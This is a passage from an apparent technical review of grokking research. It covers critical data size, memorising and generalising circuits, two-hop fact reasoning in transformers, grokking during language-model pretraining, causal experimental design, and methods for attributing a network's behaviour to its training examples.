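Much of this delay probably comes from the enlarged weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.001% per step. At that rate, weight decay alone would take ln(10)/0.00001, or about 230,000 steps, to undo a tenfold increase. Gradients also change the weights, so this estimate is rough, but it is of the same order as the observed delay. Networks grok modular addition without enlarged weights, so the delay on IMDB is weaker evidence that networks trained on text go through a similar transition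 without them.

| Dataset | Full training set | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 113 | 9,576 | near-perfect test accuracy with 2,000 pairs, below 50% with 1,500 |
| IMDB | 21,072 | test accuracy of about 67% on small subsets, about 80% on larger ones |
| Yelp | 352,232 | a delay appears with 10% of the reviews, and accuracy is about 5% lower than with all of them |
| Natural-Instructions task | 6,500 | generalisation becomes slower with less data, with unstable training accuracy |

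The 2,000 addition pairs are 16% of the table, a smaller share than Nanda and colleagues' transformer needed to generalise within its training time. This threshold, too, therefore depends on the network and how it is trained.

The paper defines the critical data size as the smallest number of examples with which a network reaches a chosen test accuracy. Varma and colleagues use a different critical size, which depends on circuit efficiency. For the dataset of pairs, the chosen accuracy hardly matters, because accuracy rises from below 50% to nearly 100% between 1,500 and 2,000 pairs. On Yelp, however, removing nine tenths of the reviews lowers accuracy by only about 5%, so the critical size depends almost entirely on the chosen accuracy.

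The researchers took the critical size to be the training set size at which the number of steps needed to generalise peaked. On IMDB, networks trained on less data than this took fewer steps but also reached a lower accuracy. Finding the peak therefore means comparing the time needed for weak generalisation with the time needed for good generalisation.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* also claims that the critical size rises with model size. On IMDB, as transformers widened from a hidden size of 16 to 256, they needed a larger share of the reviews to reach 80% accuracy. Deeper networks also needed more data. In modular addition, by contrast, wider networks generalised from fewer pairs. The enlarged initial weights may explain part of the disagreement. If weight decay takes longer to bring a large network's weights down to a suitable norm, the network will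 look worse at any fixed stopping point. Repeating the experiment with ordinary initial weights would help to settle this.

### Memorisation when chance is 50%

Test accuracy is harder to interpret when there are only two possible answers, because a random guess is right half the time. If a network has learned to classify a share s of the reviews and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2. An accuracy of 67% then means that it has learned to classify only 34% of them, and 87% means 74%. For addition modulo 113, a guess is right less than 1% of the time, so accuracy is almost equal to s.

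A network could also score above 50% on new reviews by comparing them with memorised ones. Positive reviews tend to share words such as "wonderful", so giving a new review the label of the most similar stored review will often work. An accuracy of 67% on reviews could therefore come from memorised examples, from general cues, or from both. In an addition task, a lookup table helps little with new pairs of numbers because neighbouring pairs usually have different answers. The exception is when the table already contains the same two numbers in reverse order.

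No exact rule predicts a review's label, so even a network that generalises probably has to keep memorising. If its general cues are right for 87% of the training reviews, as they are for the test reviews, it must fit the other 2,700 or so some other way. The memorising circuit would then remain alongside the generalising one, much as in the networks of Doshi and colleagues that generalised while also storing wrong labels.

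The accuracy curve alone does not show whether the circuit changed. The network may have learned useful cues early on that were masked by the enlarged random weights until weight decay shrank those weights. The researchers also plotted the parameter norm, which rose during memorisation and then fell before test accuracy jumped. But weight decay would shrink the enlarged weights whether or not the network generalised. Training the same network on shuffled labels would show how much the norm falls when there is nothing general to learn.

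### Stored facts and derived facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed a task that resembles factual knowledge but follows an exact rule. They generated random facts, each linking two entities through a relation, as in "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". These two stored facts together give the derived fact that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network had to complete derived facts it had never seen, without writing out the intermediate step.

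The standard dataset had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 stored facts. Of these, 2,000 were set aside, so the network learned them individually but never as part of a derived fact. Each of the other 38,000 leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own, so there are about 722,000 possible derived facts.

The ratio of derived to stored facts is the number of derived facts in training divided by 38,000. The table compares two ratios with the stored facts held fixed. Each entry is the number of facts a circuit has to store, excluding the 2,000 set aside.

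| | Ratio 7.2 | Ratio 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Derived facts in training | 273,600 | 684,000 |
| Share of all possible derived facts | 38% | 95% |
| Entries in a memorising circuit | 311,600 | 722,000 |
| Entries in a generalising circuit, at most | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| Accuracy on new derived facts before training accuracy levelled off | at most 9.2% | 96.7% |

At a ratio of derived to stored facts of 7.2, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps and needed about 50 times as long to generalise almost perfectly. At a ratio of 18, the network generalised with hardly any delay.

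Wang and colleagues then held the ratio at 9 and varied the number of entities. The training set grew, but the gap between fitting and generalising, measured in epochs, stayed about the same. They conclude that grokking depends on a critical data distribution, not a critical data size.

This conflicts less with the circuit-efficiency theory than it may seem to, because adding entities also enlarges the task by giving the generalising circuit more facts to store. Varma and colleagues' critical size applies to one fixed task, and it could well grow in proportion to the number of stored facts, much as the data needed for modular addition seemed to grow with p.

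The experiment also does not separate the effect of the ratio from that of the training fraction. With 20 facts per entity, a ratio of 9 always puts about 47% of the possible derived facts in the training set, however many entities there are. Giving each entity 40 facts would separate the two, because the same ratio would then put about 24% in the training set.

Another task in the paper gives some support to the ratio. The network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to identify the older of two entities. It grokked at a ratio of 7.2, although the training set contained less than 1% of the possible comparisons. So a ratio near 7 was enough at very different training fractions, but the tasks differ too much to test the ratio closely.

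### How the network answers a two-step question

Wang and colleagues examined their eight-layer transformers with two methods. The logit lens multiplies an internal state by the network's output matrix to find the word the state most resembles, which can reveal information present in that state. Causal tracing tests whether the network uses that information. It runs the network on a changed question, copies one internal state from that run into a run on the original question, and checks whether the answer changes.

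After grokking, the network answers in two steps:

1. The lower layers read "Barack" and "wife" and retrieve Michelle, who is called the bridge entity because she connects the two facts. They also keep "born in" available for later.
2. The upper layers, from layer 5 onwards, combine Michelle with "born in" and retrieve 1964.

Before grokking, the state at layer 5 already resembled the bridge entity, but changing that state had little effect on the answer. The effect grew strongly during grokking. The network therefore seems to have first linked each whole question directly to its answer, and only later used the bridge entity. This is evidence of a change in mechanism, which the accuracy curves on reviews do not provide.

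Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also found that a network can encode information before it uses it. They could decode the bridge entity in 92% of cases while the network was still memorising. They then copied the state that encoded this entity into a different question. A network that used the state would apply the new question's second relation to the copied entity, but the network almost never did this until it had begun to generalise.

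Wang and colleagues explain the transition by circuit efficiency, using the number of stored entries as a stand-in for parameter norm. A memorising circuit needs one entry for every stored and every derived fact. The generalising circuit holds each stored fact once in its lower layers, and again in its upper layers if the fact is used in a second step. That is at most two entries per stored fact, so memorising becomes less efficient relative to generalising as the ratio of derived to stored facts rises. Stronger weight decay also made the networks grok sooner, which fits this explanation.

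Counting entries does not predict a critical ratio, however. Each new derived fact adds one entry to the memorising circuit and at most one to the generalising circuit, so by this count the generalising circuit never needs more entries than the memorising one, even at a ratio of 0.1. A threshold would have to come from something else the circuits need, such as the weights that connect the two steps. The count also doesn't predict how quickly a network should switch circuits.

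### Facts that never appear in combination

The networks never learned to combine the facts that Wang and colleagues had set aside, even after two million training steps. This is because the circuit's upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step of reasoning, and training does not lead them to store facts that never appear in that step. The comparison task avoids this problem because the lower layers retrieve both entities' ages in parallel. Networks could therefore correctly compare entities whose ages they had learned only as individual facts.

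Ye and colleagues tested the importance of the second step by choosing some facts and removing from the training data every derived fact that used them in that step. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, even when the same facts remained in training individually and in first steps. Its other answers were unaffected.

Their result suggests another reason why the ratio, φ, matters. If researchers choose derived facts at random, the number of times a stored fact appears in a second step roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean φ. About e^(−φ) of the stored facts therefore never appear in a second step.

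| Ratio | Stored facts never used in a second step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3.6 | 2.7% |
| 7.2 | 0.07% |

The network should remain unable to answer about the same share of new two-step questions however long it trains. A low ratio therefore limits final accuracy as well as the speed of generalisation. At a ratio of 7.2, coverage is almost complete, so missing facts cannot explain why generalisation still took 50 times as long as fitting the training data. Repetition may also matter, since Ye and colleagues found that their network learned to use a fact in second steps sooner when the fact appeared there more often.

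Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment at a ratio of 7.2 and tested each step separately. The network eventually learned to use a set-aside fact in the first step, but never in the second. They then trained only the upper layers on the set-aside facts, presenting them as internal states instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the network had failed, although this extra training included no two-step questions.

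They also made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the network could use the same knowledge in both steps. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second step used a set-aside fact, and 84% when both steps did. Wang and colleagues had already found that a similar change helped. In these experiments, changing the suspected cause largely removed the failure, which is good evidence that the failure comes from the upper layers.

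### Questions about real facts

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to induce grokking on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia. Its ratio of derived to stored facts is only about 0.5. They used language models to write more facts and questions, then trained eight-layer transformers from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps. The last two columns give accuracy on questions that combine facts never combined in training.

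| Task | Stored and derived facts before | Stored and derived facts after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120 and 60 | 1,000 and 8,000 | 59% | 96% |
| Composition | 200 and 100 | 800 and 5,000 | 3% | 7% |

The comparison questions ask, for example, whether two places are in the same country. The composition questions chain two or more facts, as in the example about Barack's wife. As with invented facts, networks succeeded on comparison questions and failed on composition questions, although accuracy reached 93% on composition questions built from familiar combinations of facts. A higher ratio of derived to stored facts should not improve accuracy on the other composition questions, because the facts they need would still never appear in a second step during training.

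The improvement on comparison questions does not show that the ratio was the cause, because the additions that raised it from 0.5 to 8 also increased the number of facts and questions from 180 to 9,000. A control with 6,000 stored and 3,000 derived facts would have the same total and the original ratio. The 59% accuracy is also close to chance for yes-or-no questions. Abramov and colleagues say that even false additions can help, but they do not compare true additions with the same number of false ones.

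The paper reports accuracy curves from the best of three runs and leaves the study of circuits to future work. The results match those from invented facts, which makes a similar mechanism plausible, but nobody has located it in these networks. When full Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the short factual statements, the network learned more slowly, and its accuracy on new combinations improved only modestly.

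Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with shared layers on two-step questions from Wikidata, a large database of facts. A GPT-style network answered 79% of questions correctly when the second step used a set-aside fact, and 66% when both steps did. They give no results for ordinary networks on these questions, so we can't tell how much the shared layers contributed.

### Pretraining a language model

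Large language models usually train on most of their text only about once, whereas networks in grokking experiments train on the same examples thousands of times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in large language models. They studied ten versions of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialised knowledge.

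Accuracy in each area began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many texts, and it had to memorise more for mathematics and code than for the other areas. This delayed rise is called local grokking because it happens at different times for different groups of data.

A low loss on a text is weak evidence of memorisation here, because the model can learn from similar texts to predict one it has not yet trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.

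Part of the delay also comes from how they grouped the data. They grouped training texts by the step at which the loss settled and test questions by the step at which the answers became consistently correct, then matched groups with similar content. Any pair in which the training group settled first will show a flat loss followed by a jump in accuracy. Matching random groups in the same way would show how often such delays appear by chance.

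Li and colleagues also measured changes inside OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each input through a few of the many small networks, or experts, in each layer. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes for different texts became more alike, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. The correlation between test accuracy and the difference between routes ranged from −0.93 to −0.98 across the four areas.

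These rank correlations rest on very few points, since their values are exactly what four to six saved versions of the model would give if two of them tied. With so few versions, almost anything that changes steadily during training would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The routes give more information about the model than an accuracy curve does, but nobody tested whether changing them changes accuracy.

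Li and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data either, so their results can't show whether a language model has a critical data size or a critical ratio. To test for a critical ratio, one could pretrain several small models on the same web text with the same number of added sentences about invented people, varying only the ratio of derived to stored facts in those sentences. Causal tracing could then show whether the models that answer new two-step questions use the bridge entity.

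## What data experiments show about the causes of a circuit

Saying that certain data caused a circuit means that the same network, trained the same way on different data, would have learned a different circuit. Most of the experiments above change the training data, so they are better evidence for such claims than studies that only observe a model. But they do not all support the same claim, and some changes to the data also change other factors.

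### What a causal claim requires

A convincing experiment has to do three things.

1. Change the data and compare the results.
2. Keep the random seed, the optimiser and the length of training the same. The seed determines the initial weights and other random choices.
3. Measure the mechanism inside the network as well as its test accuracy.

The third requirement matters because high test accuracy does not always come from a general rule. Ootani trained one small network on a two-part arithmetic task, and it failed with all ten seeds. Two specialist networks, each trained on one part, succeeded with all ten seeds on the same total amount of data. A single network given the specialists' intermediate answers during training still failed every time, so those answers alone did not explain the difference. The specialists succeeded because each part has so few possible inputs that training covered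 most of them, and Ootani concludes that they memorised the answers rather than learning a general rule.

A causal claim should also specify what counts as a different circuit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the algorithm a network computes from the way its neurons implement it. The critical dataset size marks a change in algorithm, from memorising to computing the rule. Two networks that compute the same rule can still differ in how many neurons they use for it.

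### Three designs compared

The main experimental designs meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Design | Held fixed | Evidence about the mechanism | Claim it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch at several sizes | optimiser and either updates or epochs | often none beyond accuracy | more data help the generalising circuit form in a given time |
| Removing data from a trained network | optimiser and a starting point that already generalises | a biased split of the logits | the remaining data decide whether the circuit survives |
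| Changing labels | inputs, number of examples, number of updates | deletion of single neurons | wrong labels lead to extra memorising neurons |

A small training set may favour the memorising circuit in the long run or only slow the generalising one down, and training from scratch cannot easily separate these effects. Bi and colleagues went further than most of these studies by measuring how strongly a few directions dominate the internal representations. Their conclusion held when they counted the three strongest directions instead of five, but the contrast weakened when they counted ten. This measure can detect a change in mechanism without identifying the new one, because a few dominant directions do not have to form a trigonometric circuit.

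In the ungrokking experiment, networks that continued training on the larger subsets stayed accurate, so those subsets served as controls. I think the experiment is the best evidence that the number of examples affects which circuit a network keeps. Its weakness is that Varma and colleagues measured the two circuits with a biased logit split, and the bias changes with training set size, the same variable the experiment changes. A more direct check would be to delete the trigonometric part of the logits after ungrokking and measure training accuracy, which should barely fall if the network has gone back to memorising.

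Changing labels provides better evidence about the mechanism, since Doshi and colleagues could delete periodic and memorising neurons separately. But each wrong label replaces a correct example, so adding wrong labels also reduces the amount of correct training data.

Ye and colleagues probably came closest to the full standard when they removed the training questions that used certain facts in the second step. The network failed only on questions that needed those facts in that step, so its other answers served as a control within the same network.

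### Confounds

When training uses small batches, a larger dataset means either more updates or fewer passes through the data. Ootani fixed the maximum number of epochs and used batches of 16, so a network with 4,000 examples could receive about eight times as many updates as one with 500. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore have come from more training. Bi and colleagues instead limited the number of updates, which allowed fewer passes through larger datasets. At p = 251, the limit allows about 2,170 passes through 15% of the table but only about 410 through 80%. Training on the whole set at every step avoids the problem.

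If the test set is whatever remains after the training set is chosen, changing the training set also changes the test set. In modular addition, a larger training set also contains the reversed pair (b, a) for a larger share of the held-out pairs (a, b), which raises the score of a lookup table that ignores order. Ootani kept the test set fixed for the four-digit tasks by testing every network on the same 1,000 held-out examples. For modular addition, the fixed test set should contain both orders of each pair.

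**Seed variance.** In Kataria's sweep, differences in initialisation accounted for only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to generalise. But the sweep covered a very wide range of settings, and near a threshold the seed can determine whether a network generalises before training stops. Ootani's single runs suggested that one task was too hard for the network, that the number of processor threads controlled grokking, and that using a graphics processor suppressed it. None of these conclusions held when the experiments were repeated with many seeds. Changing the processor altered the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds but did not detectably change the overall success rate. Even with ten seeds per condition, Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points as noise.

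A random seed often determines both the initial weights and which pairs go into training. Separating the two effects requires several random training sets, each combined with the same set of initialisations.

### Other causes that act on the same data

The size of a network's initial weights can determine whether it groks. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 70% of the p = 113 table. They kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same and multiplied the initial weights by different factors. They counted a run as grokking if the delay between reaching high training accuracy and reaching high test accuracy was longer than the time needed to reach high training accuracy. By this definition, networks learned steadily with factors up to about 0.4 and grokked with larger ones.

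The networks learned periodic neurons whether they grokked or learned steadily. Their average inverse participation ratio was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, both fairly near the 0.5 expected if each neuron used the sine and cosine of one frequency. Changing the initial weights therefore affected the delay much more than it affected the algorithm. A long delay does not show that a network has too little data, since here it appeared with 70% of the table and disappeared when the initial weights changed and the training set stayed the same.

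The steadily trained networks with small initial weights also stored the rule more compactly, so Manning-Coe and colleagues could delete more of the networks' weights before accuracy fell. This advantage disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200.

Sager and colleagues held the data and the initial weights fixed and changed the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. They trained networks on addition mod 31 and measured how evenly the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer contributed to the next layer. If aⱼ is the length of neuron j's vector of outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

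(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The effective number of neurons is 4 for four neurons with lengths of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and 2 if the lengths are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

In ordinary training, some neurons receive much smaller gradients than others, and weight decay shrinks their outgoing weights almost to zero. Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradient of every neuron in the layer to the same size without changing its direction. The effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, and the networks still used the trigonometric algorithm. When the researchers made the same change after a network had grokked, its circuit spread over almost the whole layer within 300 epochs.

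Rescaling only each neuron's weight decay, with the gradients unchanged, spread the circuit just as widely. Equalising the gradients without changing each neuron's ratio of gradient to weight decay kept the circuit concentrated. This is good evidence that the ratio controls how many neurons the circuit uses, at least in networks where weight decay is added to the gradient before the optimiser rescales it.

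Networks trained with feedback alignment or sign-SGD fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. Feedback alignment sends error signals back through fixed random weights instead of the network's own, and sign-SGD keeps only the sign of each part of the gradient. These networks might have generalised later, but networks trained with other learning rules generalised from the same data within that time.

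These results mean that any threshold in the number of examples holds for a particular learning rule and scale of initial weights, but the data is no less of a cause. To find out how the causes interact, researchers would have to vary the number of examples together with the learning rule or the scale of initial weights.

### From dataset size to single examples

A curve showing how a circuit depends on dataset size also determines the average effect of a single example. The derivation below starts from definitions, and none of these studies reports the result.

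Let A(S) be the strength of the generalising circuit after training on the set S, averaged over seeds and measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Ā(n) be the average of A(S) over all possible training sets of n pairs. If we take a random set of n pairs and add a random pair from the rest of the table, we get a random set of n + 1 pairs, and every such set is equally likely. The average effect of the added pair is therefore

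Δ(n) = Ā(n + 1) − Ā(n)

Adding these effects from size m up to size N − 1 cancels all the terms in between:

Δ(m) + Δ(m + 1) + … + Δ(N − 1) = Ā(N) − Ā(m)

The dataset-size curve is thus the running total of the average effects of single examples.

Suppose that Ā is 0 for sets of up to 500 pairs, rises linearly to 1 at 1,200 pairs, and stays there. The average effect of one more pair is then 1/700, or about 0.0014, between 500 and 1,200 pairs, and zero elsewhere. The table shows what happens when we remove random pairs and retrain.

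| Pairs before | Pairs removed | Pairs left | Average change in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,831 | 1 | 3,830 | 0 |
| 3,831 | 2,631 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 3,831 | 2,981 | 850 | −0.5 |
| 3,831 | 3,331 | 500 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 999 | −0.0014 |

With 3,831 pairs, removing any one has no effect on average, because the rest are more than enough to support the generalising circuit. Removing 3,331 pairs, which leaves 500, destroys the circuit. We cannot predict this by adding up the effects of removing each pair separately from the full set, because they sum to zero. A pair's effect depends on how many others remain, and is visible only when the set has fewer than 1,200 pairs.

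Circuit efficiency could explain this pattern. Each new training pair should make memorisation slightly less efficient, but the effect is visible only when the memorising and generalising circuits are almost equally efficient.

Individual pairs can have an effect even when the average effect is zero, because some may help and others harm. A pair may matter a great deal if it is the only one that contains a particular number. The average effect also depends on whether the network starts out new or has already grokked. Networks that have already grokked need fewer pairs to keep the rule than new networks seem to need to learn it, so the same pair could have a measurable effect in one experiment and none in the other.

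### Why single-example effects are hard to measure

Researchers usually define an example's effect by retraining without it and comparing the results, a method called leave-one-out training. In the case above, the largest average effect is 1/700. If about half of the runs near the threshold generalise, researchers would need about 980,000 runs with the pair and as many without it to measure a difference of 1/700 with a standard error half that size.

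The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the general rule that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error. Removing larger groups of pairs is therefore far more practical. Removing seventy pairs would change A by 0.1, and about 200 runs per condition would measure that change with the same relative precision.

Using the same seeds in both conditions helps only partly. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, 16% of seeds had a different outcome, compared with about 38% expected between two unrelated sets of runs with the same success rates. If removing one pair disturbs training about as much as rounding errors do, matching seeds would cut the number of runs needed by somewhat more than half.

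The same problem appears in experiments on other tasks. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found almost no correlation between leave-one-out scores computed with different initialisations, data orders and batch sizes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained many small networks on data about concrete. Removing one example shifted the average prediction slightly, but detecting the shift took a very large number of runs. Predictions varied so much between runs that ordinary leave-one-out comparisons had a correlation close to zero.

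*f-INE* (2025) includes this randomness in its definition of influence. It compares the range of results from training with an example to the range without it, and measures the example's influence by how easily one can tell the two ranges apart. By that definition, a typical example in a large addition dataset would have almost no influence.

### Dividing one training run among its examples

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each example contributed to the original training run, rather than retraining the network without it. It divides the network's output among its training examples, weights and training steps.

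At each step, the optimiser moves the weights by an amount that is a sum of one part for each example and one part for weight decay. The part for an example includes gradients from earlier steps, because the optimiser keeps a running average of them. To find how much a step changed the output for some input, Eichin and colleagues average the output's sensitivity to each weight along the straight line between the old and new weights, then multiply by how far that weight moved. Adding up all the steps gives

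final output = initial output + Σ (contributions of examples) + Σ (contributions of weight decay)

where each contribution belongs to one weight at one step. Researchers can then add up the contributions for a single example, a whole layer or a phase of training.

The formula is exact, but computing it requires approximating the average along each line with a limited number of points. For a transformer trained on addition mod 113, ten points per step reproduced only 75% of the network's answers, while 100 points reproduced all of them and matched its probabilities almost exactly. For two image classifiers, ten points were enough to reproduce over 99% of the answers.

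The transformer trained on 4,000 pairs, with each sum in only one order, so it could not raise its test accuracy by having seen the same sums reversed. It fitted its training set by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. During memorisation, the largest contributions came from the decoder, the layer that produces the logits. The attention and MLP layers then became more important as the generalising circuit began to form. Late in training, contributions from weight decay became relatively larger, while the input embeddings and the decoder adjusted to the representation that had formed between them. Nanda and colleagues described this last phase as the removal of memorisation, and Eichin and colleagues add that the outer layers align with the new circuit.

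After memorisation, the examples also began to affect each other's predictions in a regular pattern that depended on the difference between their answers. This pattern first repeated about every second answer, and later at longer intervals.

Eichin and colleagues tested the middle layers by copying the attention layer and the first MLP layer from the grokked network into new networks with otherwise random weights. The new networks generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying only the attention layer also worked if it came from late enough in training. They also put the final outer layers into earlier versions of the network, which raised accuracy by over 15%, while other combinations of layers lowered it. These experiments change the suspected cause directly, so they are good evidence that the middle layers contain much of the generalising circuit, but they do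 not show which examples produced those layers.

### Contributions are not counterfactual effects

An example can contribute a great deal to a training run even if the result would have been the same without it. Suppose a model outputs w × x, where its single weight w starts at 0, and it trains on two identical examples in which x = 1 and the right answer is 1. Without weight decay, gradient descent moves w to 1. Both examples have the same gradient at every step, so each contributes half of the final output. But if we remove one of them and train again, w still reaches 1, so the leave-one-out effect of each example is zero.

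The same thing can happen in modular addition, where many pairs support the same rule. Dividing a network's output among its 3,831 training pairs would give nearly every pair a share, even if removing any one of them left the circuit intact.

Removing an example also changes how the network learns from the others, because their errors and gradients would differ at later steps. The AdamW optimiser scales each update by the recent size of the examples' combined gradients, so that scaling would change too. ExPLAIND uses the weights and scaling from the original run, so it does not account for these changes. Near a data threshold, removing a group of pairs could lead the network to keep memorising, and the contributions from the original run would then describe a circuit that no longer forms.

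Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to give causal explanations. They retrained image classifiers on many random subsets of their data and tested how well the method's scores predicted the outputs. For pictures of cats and dogs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.06, and two established methods for attributing outputs to training data both scored 0.05. They did not run this test on modular addition. There, the test would need subsets of the 4,000 pairs small enough for some networks to fail to learn the rule, because nearly all networks retrained on subsets well above the threshold would learn the same one.
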